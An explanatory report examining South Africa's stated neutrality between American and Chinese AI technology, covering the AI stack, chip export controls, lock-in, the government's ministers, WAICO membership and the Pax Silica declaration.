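# South Africa's refusal to choose between American and Chinese AI

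## What is an AI stack, and why might a country have to choose one?

South Africa buys artificial intelligence technology from American and Chinese companies, and its government does not want to choose between them. In August 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, rejected the idea that the country must align with Washington or Beijing on AI, a position he calls neutrality (van Rooyen, 2026, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*, TechCentral). South Africa is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that 29 countries set up in July 2026. It has not joined Pax Silica, a non-binding pact on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. In August 2026 the pact had 24 signatories, none of them African (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI neutrality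 has not yet been tested*).

Whether a country can refuse to choose between American and Chinese AI depends partly on how the technology fits together. An AI service relies on several other products, usually from several companies, and people in the industry call the combination a stack.

### The layers

In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, divided the AI stack into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications (Huang, 2026). The division is convenient, though Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips and the essay is partly a case for building more of everything. Minerals belong at the bottom alongside energy, since nobody can make a chip without them.

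| Layer | What it provides | An American supplier | A Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals and energy | Metals for the hardware, electricity to run it | MP Materials (rare earths) | China Northern Rare Earth |
| Chips | Processors that do the calculations | Nvidia | Huawei, with its Ascend chips |
| Data centres and cloud | Buildings full of chips, and the business of renting them out over the internet | Amazon Web Services | Alibaba Cloud |
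| Models | The trained systems that produce the answers | OpenAI, with GPT | DeepSeek |
| Applications | The products people open and use | Microsoft Copilot | ByteDance's chatbot Doubao |

Suppose a clerk in Pretoria asks a chatbot to summarise a letter. The chatbot is the application. It passes the letter to a model, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that a company has tuned by training on enormous amounts of text. Chips perform the billions upon billions of multiplications needed to produce the summary, many at a time. The chips sit in a data centre, perhaps in Johannesburg or Ireland, and the company behind the chatbot may well rent them from a cloud provider. The data centre runs on electricity. If any of these layers fails, or a supplier withdraws it, the clerk gets no summary.

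The national labels in the table are approximate. Nvidia designs its H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Countries mostly generate their own electricity, though they may import the solar panels or turbines. In the minerals layer, China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets to retaliate against American controls on chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

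Models are the easiest part of the stack to move between countries. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it. A South African university could therefore run a Chinese model on American chips without the day-to-day involvement of any company in either country. Huang's essay gives an example of this mixing when it praises DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, for increasing demand for chips, which Nvidia sells.

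### How one stack became two

Chinese AI companies used to build largely on American chips. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes an Associated Press interview in which Huang said Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before Washington imposed export controls (rules by which a government licenses or forbids the sale of technology abroad). The figure is Nvidia's own, and Huang wanted the controls loosened.

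The first controls targeted individual companies. During Donald Trump's first term, the US Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. In 2020 the department claimed authority over any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Chip factories outside the United States also depend on American tools, so this cut Huawei off from them too.

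*The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) records that the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022. The Congressional Research Service traces the later changes to the chips and the rules. Nvidia modified its restricted designs by slowing the connection between chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, which put the new versions just under the legal limit. DeepSeek used one of these slowed chips, the H800, for its language model. In 2023 the US government restricted the slowed versions too, and Nvidia designed another set, including the H20. In 2025 the Commerce Department first required a licence for the H20 and then approved sales, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

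By then the Chinese government also wanted to keep American chips out, so that Chinese companies would depend less on American technology. Washington eased its licensing policy for the more powerful H200 in January 2026, but Beijing restricted imports of it. Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. The separation therefore no longer depends on American policy alone, since Beijing could keep the chips out even if Washington dropped every control.

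Huawei has filled much of the gap with its Ascend chips. In September 2025 it announced three new series for the following three years and said it would keep developing the line "both in China and around the world". Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

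China adopted a national plan for a world-leading semiconductor industry in 2014, years before the controls, so the controls alone did not create the Chinese stack. They "clearly accelerated" a long-standing drive for self-reliance, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS.

An AI stack includes the software that models need to run on its chips. Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei has a separate toolkit, CANN, and developers who switch between them have to adapt and retest their code. Chinese developers have been doing that work. Huawei trains its own Pangu models on its Ascend chips and aims for Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). In April 2026, Nkosinathi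 Ndlovu wrote in TechCentral that Chinese language models running on Huawei's chips were the most visible sign that the two stacks were diverging.

The American and Chinese stacks are diverging but have not yet separated. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Chinese chips had passed half of their home market in 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. A buyer outside both countries can still combine parts from each.

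### Lock-in

An Android phone may well be cheaper for someone who has used an iPhone for ten years, but their paid apps will not carry over, their photos are in Apple's online storage, and their Apple Watch will not pair with the new phone. Most people therefore buy another iPhone. Economists call this lock-in. Once a customer's software, staff and data depend on one supplier, switching can take so much money and work that the customer stays even when a rival's product is better.

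How hard it is for an organisation to switch AI suppliers depends on the layer of the stack. A bank that rents a model over the internet may be able to connect its software to a competitor's model in an afternoon, then spend some weeks checking that the answers are still good enough. Changing cloud provider takes longer, because the bank has to move its records and rebuild whatever it made with the old provider's tools, and its engineers have to learn new ones. A data-centre owner who wants to replace Nvidia chips with another company's would have to buy new hardware and adapt the code that runs on it.

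A country could end up in one camp without anybody deciding that it should. A ministry picks a cloud platform because the price is good, a university picks chips that its researchers already know, and ten years later most of the public sector runs on one country's technology. TechCentral raised this possibility for South Africa. It said companies and public institutions were choosing cloud platforms, networking equipment and models with long-term switching costs, and that procurement policy had no way to deal with the geopolitical side of those choices.

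A government can also press other countries to choose. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American controls, and warned that using them would itself be a violation. Two months later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promoted exports of the whole American stack, from hardware to standards, "to countries that join America's AI alliance", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Under a rule Washington wrote in November 2026, data centres outside the United States and China that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain American licences within 90 days or face export restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule names five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, as places where chips are more likely to leak to China,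 and shipments of advanced chips there now need a licence. South Africa is not one of the five, but a South African data centre with a large Chinese customer would seem to need a licence to serve that customer, just as a Malaysian one would.

Even a country that never chooses bears some of the cost. Ralph Mupita, chief executive of the South African mobile operator MTN, warned in March 2026 that technical standards might split as the industry moves to 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Two incompatible sets of equipment would each sell in smaller numbers and so cost more, and Mupita thought smaller economies like those in Africa could fall further behind as a result.

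### Who speaks for South Africa

Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, a liberal and business-friendly party that spent decades in opposition. The African National Congress (ANC) had governed since apartheid ended in 1994, but it lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election and had to form a coalition, which the Democratic Alliance joined. Malatsi runs the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, which is responsible for AI policy. The department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, and Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April.

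The ANC kept the foreign ministry. In *Striving to Excel*, a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, van Nieuwkerk judges that the ANC, as the largest party in the coalition, will continue to set the country's foreign policy agenda. The coalition partners disagree on major questions, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Malatsi therefore speaks about Washington and Beijing as a technology minister from the junior party, without control over foreign policy.

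Blade Nzimande, the minister of science, technology and innovation, is a former general secretary of the South African Communist Party, an old ally of the ANC. Cyril Ramaphosa, of the ANC, has been president since 2018. In November 2026 Ramaphosa visited Silicon Valley with a delegation that included Malatsi (Patel, *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*, 2026). He told an audience at Stanford University that South Africa wanted to help invent AI technology and not only receive it, according to *South Africa seeks bigger role in global AI value chain* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

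Malatsi's neutrality follows a long tradition. In 1994, the year of its first democratic election, South Africa joined the Non-Aligned Movement, the grouping of states that had refused to side with Washington or Moscow in the Cold War. Van Nieuwkerk describes its governments since then as trying to balance anti-imperialist rhetoric against trade and investment ties with the West, and the present coalition declares an "active, nonaligned" foreign policy. In 2010, however, South Africa joined Brazil, Russia, India and China in the BRICS group, and van Nieuwkerk finds that its non-alignment gives priority to that group, under China's leadership. In 2024 Pretoria and Beijing upgraded their relationship to an "all-round strategic cooperative partnership". South Africa trades too much with both China and the West to want to lose either. Van Nieuwkerk puts two-way trade with China at more than $35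 billion, trade with the United States at about $18 billion in 2022, and trade with the European Union at $55.5 billion, more than the other two combined.

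## What did Malatsi say, and what did he leave open?

Malatsi discussed neutrality with TechCentral twice in August 2026. He first did so in van Rooyen's exclusive interview of 5 August, where he refused to align with Washington or Beijing. The news site iAfrica covered the interview that afternoon in Whitehead's *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI* (2026).

Refusing to align with a government is different from refusing to choose a technology. A country can stay out of every American and Chinese pact and still run its whole public service on Microsoft's cloud. It can also sign a pact with Washington while its mobile operators keep buying equipment from Huawei. Malatsi seems to have meant both, but the reasons and risks are different for each.

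The case for keeping both sets of suppliers is mostly economic, and it doesn't settle which diplomatic agreements a government should sign. iAfrica tagged its article with the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which had come out the day before the interview. In it the Bank argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building enormous all-purpose models, but that they have to adapt the tools they import to local languages and institutions. A country that follows this advice will depend on models that others have built, so it has good reason to want a wide choice of them. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release for the report, the Bank also told governments to act swiftly on gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

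### The answers of 20 August

The second exchange was about one of those agreements, the American supply-chain pact Pax Silica. TechCentral asked Malatsi a series of questions about it and published his answers on 20 August.

| What TechCentral wanted to know | What Malatsi answered |
|---|---|
| Had Washington approached South Africa about joining? | If anyone did, the government would consider the request "on its merits and through the correct diplomatic processes" |
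| Which department leads on this, and had cabinet discussed the pact? | The government would consider any request "at the appropriate level" |
| Is South Africa losing out by staying outside? | Investment by global technology companies "exhibits confidence in our current strategies" |
| How does neutrality protect access to advanced chips, if Washington licenses them to trusted partners? | "Neutrality allows us to approach all considerations free from geopolitical barriers" |

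TechCentral took Malatsi's first answer as a sign that Washington had not asked. That is probably right, since he said "should we be approached", which is an odd way to talk about something that has already happened. But he did not deny that Washington had asked, and a minister who knew of a quiet approach to the foreign ministry could have given the same answer.

Malatsi's point about investment is weak evidence for neutrality. Amazon opened its Cape Town cloud region in 2020, four years before he became minister and five before Pax Silica existed, so that decision cannot have reflected confidence in his strategy. Companies that have invested since then may have considered South Africa's diplomacy, but they probably looked first at customers, electricity and undersea cables.

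Malatsi's answer on chips did not address the question. TechCentral had asked about a decision that Washington would make, and he described how South Africa makes its own decisions. South African officials could keep an open mind and still not get a licence for the processors. Malatsi added that the government would keep trying to preserve access to the best available technology, but he did not say how.

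### Four things neutrality could mean

TechCentral used "neutral" in its headline on 5 August, and Malatsi himself used "neutrality" on 20 August. Neutrality could mean at least four policies: joining no bloc, joining any bloc that is useful, buying from both sides, or taking no side on the rules for AI. The differences would show if Washington invited South Africa to join Pax Silica next month.

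Malatsi said he would consider the request to join Pax Silica, the American pact. If he had a rule against joining blocs, he would have said that South Africa does not join them. The government would then have had to explain why it helped found WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation. Before the August answers, Malatsi had assured TechCentral that joining WAICO did not bind the country to anything, and that it "is not choosing sides". Pax Silica is also non-binding, so by the same reasoning South Africa could join it and still call itself neutral.

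If neutrality means joining whatever is useful, Pretoria would read the terms of the invitation and work out what it could gain. The phrase "on its merits" comes close to defining this policy. India already does something similar, belonging to BRICS alongside China while having signed Pax Silica, and its diplomats are fairly open about taking what they can from each relationship. Foreign-policy writers call this multi-alignment.

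Other governments can refuse to go along with multi-alignment. In August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both the American and the Chinese groupings on AI, and it had drawn American criticism for that, as TechCentral noted. A US official told Reuters, "You can't have it both ways." An American invitation to South Africa might therefore come with a demand to leave WAICO. Malatsi did not say what he would do in that case, though it is when his position would matter most.

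Buying from both sides is the least demanding of the four meanings. It would require little of the government, because South African companies and universities already do most of the buying and nobody has told them to stop. The invitation would not affect it, at least until Washington attached conditions to what South Africans could buy. Malatsi's aim of preserving access to the best technology fits this meaning. So does President Ramaphosa's talk at Stanford in November, where, according to Xinhua, he welcomed further investment in data centres on the condition that foreign partners help to build local capabilities. An American or a Chinese company could meet that condition.

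Malatsi's August answers do not address the rules for AI, including what companies must disclose, who controls the data, and how far a state may restrict technology on its own territory. South Africa would find it hard to claim that it takes no side on these rules, because it belongs to BRICS, whose members have a position of their own that is not simply Beijing's. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), says the BRICS countries are trying to move the international debate away from an ethics that they think favours rich countries and towards digital sovereignty (a state's control over the data and technology within its borders) and rights to development.

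Malatsi's words best fit a mixture of two of these policies, buying from both countries and joining any grouping that looks worthwhile. That is a defensible policy for a middle-sized economy. But "neutrality" is a strange name for it, and South Africa's foreign ministry had rejected the word six weeks before the interview.

### One minister's account

The objection from the Department of International Relations and Cooperation (DIRCO) came out of a quarrel with the American ambassador. Relations between the two countries had worsened after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, as Patel recounts in *South Africa rebukes US envoy, reaffirms non‑aligned foreign policy* (2026). In June 2026 DIRCO responded to the ambassador's public remarks with a statement, *Non-alignment must not be conflated with neutrality* (2026). It complained that the United States was scrutinising South Africa for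 engaging with Iran and China while dealing with both countries itself. It said South Africa would not give in to pressure to take sides and reserved the right to cultivate relations "across the global spectrum".

The ministry did not explain the distinction in its title, but diplomats have long drawn it. A neutral state stays out of other countries' quarrels and treats the parties alike, as Switzerland has traditionally done in wars. A non-aligned state joins none of the rival camps but can still take a position, even a strong one, on a particular quarrel, as South Africa did in 2023 when it took Israel to the International Court of Justice over Gaza. That would be hard to call neutral, and the ANC does not want to give up the freedom to do such things.

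The two ministries hold similar positions. The foreign ministry refuses "to take sides", and Malatsi says that South Africa is not choosing sides. His position therefore has support in the part of government that the ANC controls, although that support doesn't extend to the word "neutral". However, the June statement was about foreign policy in general and did not mention AI. The difference in wording could cause trouble abroad, because an American or Chinese official who hears "neutral" may expect South Africa to treat the two countries equally, which the foreign ministry has not promised.

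It is less clear whether cabinet has adopted neutrality on AI. Malatsi did not point to a cabinet decision when TechCentral asked about one, so the safest reading is that he was giving his own account of how the government's general foreign policy applies to AI. He could not sign Pax Silica on his own authority, because section 231 of South Africa's constitution makes the national executive as a whole responsible for negotiating and signing international agreements. Important treaties also need the approval of both houses of Parliament, though a non-binding declaration might well not need a vote. Malatsi presumably meant the foreign ministry when he referred to "the correct diplomatic processes".

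Other ministers also speak for South Africa on AI. Blade Nzimande, the science minister, handled the talks with China in July. He met his Chinese counterpart, Yin Hejun, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to discuss closer scientific cooperation, according to allAfrica's *South Africa, China Deepen AI and Science Partnership At Global Summit* (2026). He and Yin agreed to extend their countries' collaboration to AI and quantum science, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026). Nzimande ended his visit with a meeting at Huawei.

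Four months later, Nzimande closed a conference on South Africa and AI in San Jose, California, where he was travelling with the president's delegation. He wanted to see "tangible projects under implementation" within 45 to 90 days, depending on what the president decided, according to *Nzimande calls for concrete AI projects following US visit* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026) reports that Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency and a former communications minister, told reporters at the same event that Ramaphosa had set a 90-day benchmark for moving from commitments to implementation, and that the government would coordinate its existing AI initiatives with the new partnerships from the trip.

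Nobody in this group contradicted Malatsi outright. But Nzimande led the dealings with Beijing, and on the American trip both he and Ntshavheni deferred to the president on timing. If Washington made an offer, Ramaphosa and the foreign ministry would probably have more say in the answer than Malatsi, who has talked most about neutrality. TechCentral was therefore right to ask which department leads, and Malatsi may have avoided the question because the government had not settled it.

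A national AI policy could settle the question, but South Africa does not have one. The April draft acknowledged that dependence on rival superpowers left the country exposed, as Ndlovu reported in *Draft AI policy* (2026). Malatsi withdrew it that month after embarrassment over the use of AI in the drafting and the hallucinations (false material that an AI model makes up) in the text, so he had no adopted policy to cite when he spoke to TechCentral in August. In September he said that a new draft would be ready by March 2027, according to Schutters's Daily Maverick article *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026).

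The new policy may not settle the question either. A week before the interview, the government planned to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy, as van Rooyen reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026). This has advantages, since a hospital and a bank need different rules. But health officials, bank regulators and schools could each end up deciding separately how far to rely on American or Chinese suppliers, and a minister's statement to a news site would give them little guidance.

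Members of Parliament have had trouble finding out what the new draft will contain. In late November the officials rewriting it told a parliamentary committee, which was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, that they had no mandate to brief its members, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The president's 90 days, if he counts them from the San Jose conference, will run out in mid-February 2027, so the government could be starting projects with American partners some weeks before Malatsi's March date for the new draft.

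## What did South Africa join in Shanghai?

South Africa signed an international agreement on AI in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as one of the 29 founding members of WAICO. It had no AI policy of its own at the time. Malatsi has said that membership carries no binding commitments. Whether he is right depends on what kind of document South Africa signed and what the government has done with it since.

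### From a speech to a treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, according to *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Twenty-nine countries then signed on the eve of the 2026 conference, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures two weeks later.

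| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia and the Caucasus | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | None |
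| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun counted 38 founding members in November, so at least one more country had joined by then. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a post on a personal page, relays his briefing. About a third of the members are African countries. The table includes no members of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. India is also absent, even though it belongs to BRICS.

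It is not clear who signed for South Africa. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names five of the foreign signatories, mostly deputy prime ministers, but not the South African. Blade Nzimande, the science minister, is the obvious candidate, since he was in Shanghai for the conference. But an ambassador could have signed, as several did for their countries at the end of July. Official accounts also disagree about who signed for Russia. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a Kremlin official, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta names Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister. Knowing who signed for South Africa would show which department is responsible for the agreement, and so which minister ought to explain it to Parliament.

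### What the agreement sets up

Under the agreement, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair", goals that almost any government could endorse.

WAICO's functions are more specific and include harmonising technical standards, making sure different AI systems can work together, and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a communications body for Russia and other former Soviet states, six of which signed in July.

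Sun and Zhou (2026) report in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, an article for Xinhua, that the agreement also covers WAICO's organs, decision-making procedure and membership rules. They list sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation as the principles its members will follow. They do not say how many votes each country has, who pays for the staff, or how many governments must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

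Voting rules can make a great difference to a country like South Africa. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, gives its members votes largely in proportion to the capital they put in. China has about a quarter of the votes, and since the most important decisions need three-quarters, it can block them alone. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security grouping with its secretariat in Beijing, decides by consensus, so Tajikistan can block a decision as easily as China can. The phrase "sovereign equality" is weak evidence for the second model, though it sounds closer to it, because the UN Charter also uses the phrase and gives five countries a veto.

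### What China offered, and what Nzimande promised

Xi Jinping opened the conference the day after the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he described WAICO as a major Chinese move to answer the call of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Sun and Zhou describe more practically what developing countries can expect from WAICO. Its priority is to build their ability to use AI through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges between policymakers. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage members to pursue "AI+", the Chinese government's name for its domestic programme of putting AI into every industry. In diplomacy, it will support the United Nations and work towards what Beijing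 considers a fairer system of global AI governance.

China's commercial interest is clearest in the matching service. Chinese companies can supply the chips, cloud services and models that most other members are looking for. Russia hopes to sell as well. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko expected active participation in WAICO to help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. South Africa has some AI companies, but it would use the service mainly as a customer.

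Nzimande thanked China for inviting South Africa to the launch, called Xi's opening address "deeply insightful" and reaffirmed South Africa's commitment to helping make WAICO operational, according to SAnews. He gave no sum or date, so the commitment could mean money, staff or only goodwill. His talks with Yin Hejun, the Chinese science minister, also covered joint laboratories, astronomy, cybersecurity and an exchange programme for young scientists. China had named South Africa "Country of Honour" at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, a Chinese science event due in September. Nzimande invited Yin's ministry to a South African science forum in December.

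Hardly any of this requires WAICO. Two science ministries can set up a joint laboratory without it, and South Africa already had a 2025 memorandum on AI with China. Anything WAICO adds will probably come from having many members, such as standards shared by dozens of countries or a common position at the United Nations.

### Is South Africa bound to anything?

Governments have been treating WAICO's founding agreement as a treaty rather than a declaration like Pax Silica, which makes Malatsi's claim harder to accept. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. According to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), by 18 November Russia's prime minister had signed a decree accepting it, and the foreign ministry was to notify the Chinese government.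 States don't normally take these steps for a document that creates no obligations.

A country that completes the process will therefore probably take on some binding obligations to WAICO, so "no binding commitments" is too broad a description of full membership. Founding treaties commonly require members to recognise the organisation's legal status and give its officials certain immunities, and many require a contribution to the budget. These duties are ordinary and may cost little.

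Malatsi may have been right in August simply because South Africa had only signed the agreement. China was the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Guo likewise described China as taking the lead. If so, South Africa had not completed its own approval by 6 November. Under customary international law, a government that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. South Africa could buy Nvidia chips or discuss Pax Silica with Washington without coming close to breaching that duty.

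There is no sign that members must use Chinese technology, which would be a far more serious obligation than a membership fee. Sun and Zhou report that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, and the assurance comes from Chinese state media at a time when Beijing wanted more members. It is still believable, because Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia all rely on American cloud companies, and it is hard to imagine them giving up the right to do so. Malatsi seems to be correct on this point, which matters most to South African buyers.

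Membership could still affect what South Africans buy. Suppose a provincial health department sends twenty engineers on a WAICO course in Shanghai, where they learn to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Two years later the department needs new hardware, and the engineers recommend what they know. No treaty required this, but the department is now somewhat closer to the lock-in that Malatsi wants to avoid. American companies also train African engineers on their own products, for much the same reason.

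Standards could have a stronger effect. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. If WAICO's standards ever gained that status, South African regulators would have a legal reason to follow them even without an order from WAICO. A standard that made it easy to move software between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips would help South Africa, which buys both, but one written around Huawei's toolkit would make the American equipment harder to use.

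### Parliament's part

Section 231 of the constitution normally requires both houses of Parliament to approve a treaty. The executive can bind the country without that approval if the agreement is of a "technical, administrative or executive nature", or if it needs neither ratification nor accession (joining a treaty after others have concluded it). The government must still table such an agreement in both houses within a reasonable time.

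WAICO's agreement most likely needs the two votes. China ratified it and Russia accepted it, which has the same effect in treaty law, so a signature was evidently not enough for either of them. Founding an international organisation is also hard to call routine administration. The government could still try to avoid the votes, perhaps by arguing that WAICO is a low-cost forum for exchanging ideas, but at some legal risk. In *Earthlife Africa v Minister of Energy* (2017), the Western Cape High Court set aside a nuclear agreement with Russia that the energy minister had tabled as not needing Parliament's approval. The government would have a better case with WAICO, because the nuclear agreement went into detail about building Russian reactors.

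China's claim to be first implies that South Africa's Parliament had not approved the agreement by early November, but it does not show whether a minister has tabled the agreement. Past practice suggests approval could take a long time. South Africa signed the founding articles of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 and was still only a prospective member years later.

Delay might suit the government. Until Parliament votes, the cabinet could respond to American pressure by quietly letting the WAICO agreement lapse. Leaving would be harder after Parliament approved it. In 2017, in a case brought by the Democratic Alliance, Malatsi's party, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the executive could not withdraw from the International Criminal Court without Parliament's approval. The ANC has no majority in the National Assembly, the lower house, so it would need votes from other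 parties both to approve WAICO and to leave it.

### An open forum or a Chinese bloc

China presents WAICO as open to everyone. A month before the signing it welcomed "all parties" to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Guo repeated the invitation in November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reported. The membership is also mixed. Kenya is a major non-NATO ally of the United States, a formal status that brings military cooperation, and Serbia is a candidate to join the European Union. If WAICO is as open as China says, South Africa gave up nothing by joining, and would have given up a say in how the organisation develops by staying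 away.

Others could reasonably see WAICO as mainly a Chinese project. China proposed it, hosts it and ratified first. Judging by the Russian decree, China also receives the other governments' notifications, though that alone is no cause for suspicion, since governments deposited their ratifications of the UN Charter with the United States. The imbalance in technology is more worrying. SAIIA, the South African think tank, argues that "authority follows ownership" in AI and that whoever owns the machines sets the terms. It says the sovereignty of the BRICS countries other than China is "rented" until they own more of the infrastructure, and it recommends that they pool resources. SAIIA's argument is about BRICS, but it supports joining an organisation like WAICO and also gives a reason to be wary of it, because a country that pools its resources with a much richer partner may end up renting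 infrastructure from that partner.

WAICO could be open to every country and still be dominated by China. South Africa can therefore be a member and still buy from both sides and join whatever grouping looks useful. Membership is harder to reconcile with strict neutrality, meaning equal treatment of the two powers, because South Africa has joined the Chinese-led organisation and not the American pact, though the United States does not appear to have invited it. If American officials maintain their objection to dual membership, joining WAICO could weaken South Africa's standing in Washington even if WAICO only ever runs training courses.

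The charge that WAICO is a bloc is still mostly a prediction, because in November China was working to get the organisation running. Nzimande has promised to help with that, which gives South Africa a reason to press for specific terms. It could ask for equal votes, a secretariat that Chinese officials don't run by default, and a matching service that shows a South African hospital offers from American and European suppliers alongside Chinese ones. If Beijing refused the last of these, Malatsi would find it much harder to describe WAICO as a forum that takes no side.

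## What does the United States ask of its AI partners?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Washington gathered signatures for three declarations on AI, and South Africa signed none of them. The first two would probably have given Malatsi little trouble, because neither mentions China or requires signatories to stop buying Chinese technology. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft letter with a harder demand, in which the State Department told its partners that they could not also belong to a rival organisation.

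### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank that hosted Helberg the following month. The group held a second summit in June 2026. The European Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

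The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short, and its members mostly "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". The word "shall", which treaties use for obligations, does not appear. The text sets up no budget, voting system or procedure for expelling a member. Some of its aims could still affect what a government does, and the table gives a guess at what they might mean for South Africa.

| Subject | Wording in the declaration | What Washington might want from Pretoria |
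|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | "investment security practices" | Closer checks on Chinese bids for mines or data centres |
| Sensitive technology | "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" | Help in finding restricted chips that local firms resell to China |
| Networks | "trusted information networks" | Less Huawei equipment in mobile networks |
| Subsidised exports | "complementary actions as appropriate" | Tariffs on some Chinese goods |

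A member could refuse any of these requests without breaking the declaration. A South African minister could even cite its support for "reducing excessive dependencies" as a reason to rely less on American cloud companies, although Washington plainly means dependence on China.

In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. This is only a promise to try, and the declaration does not define who counts as trusted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, called the offer a reversal of American policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including South Africa, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Carnegie noted in March 2026 that the offer had no licensing requirements attached "yet". But the declaration doesn't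 exempt members from American export controls, so signing it would not guarantee South Africa any chips.

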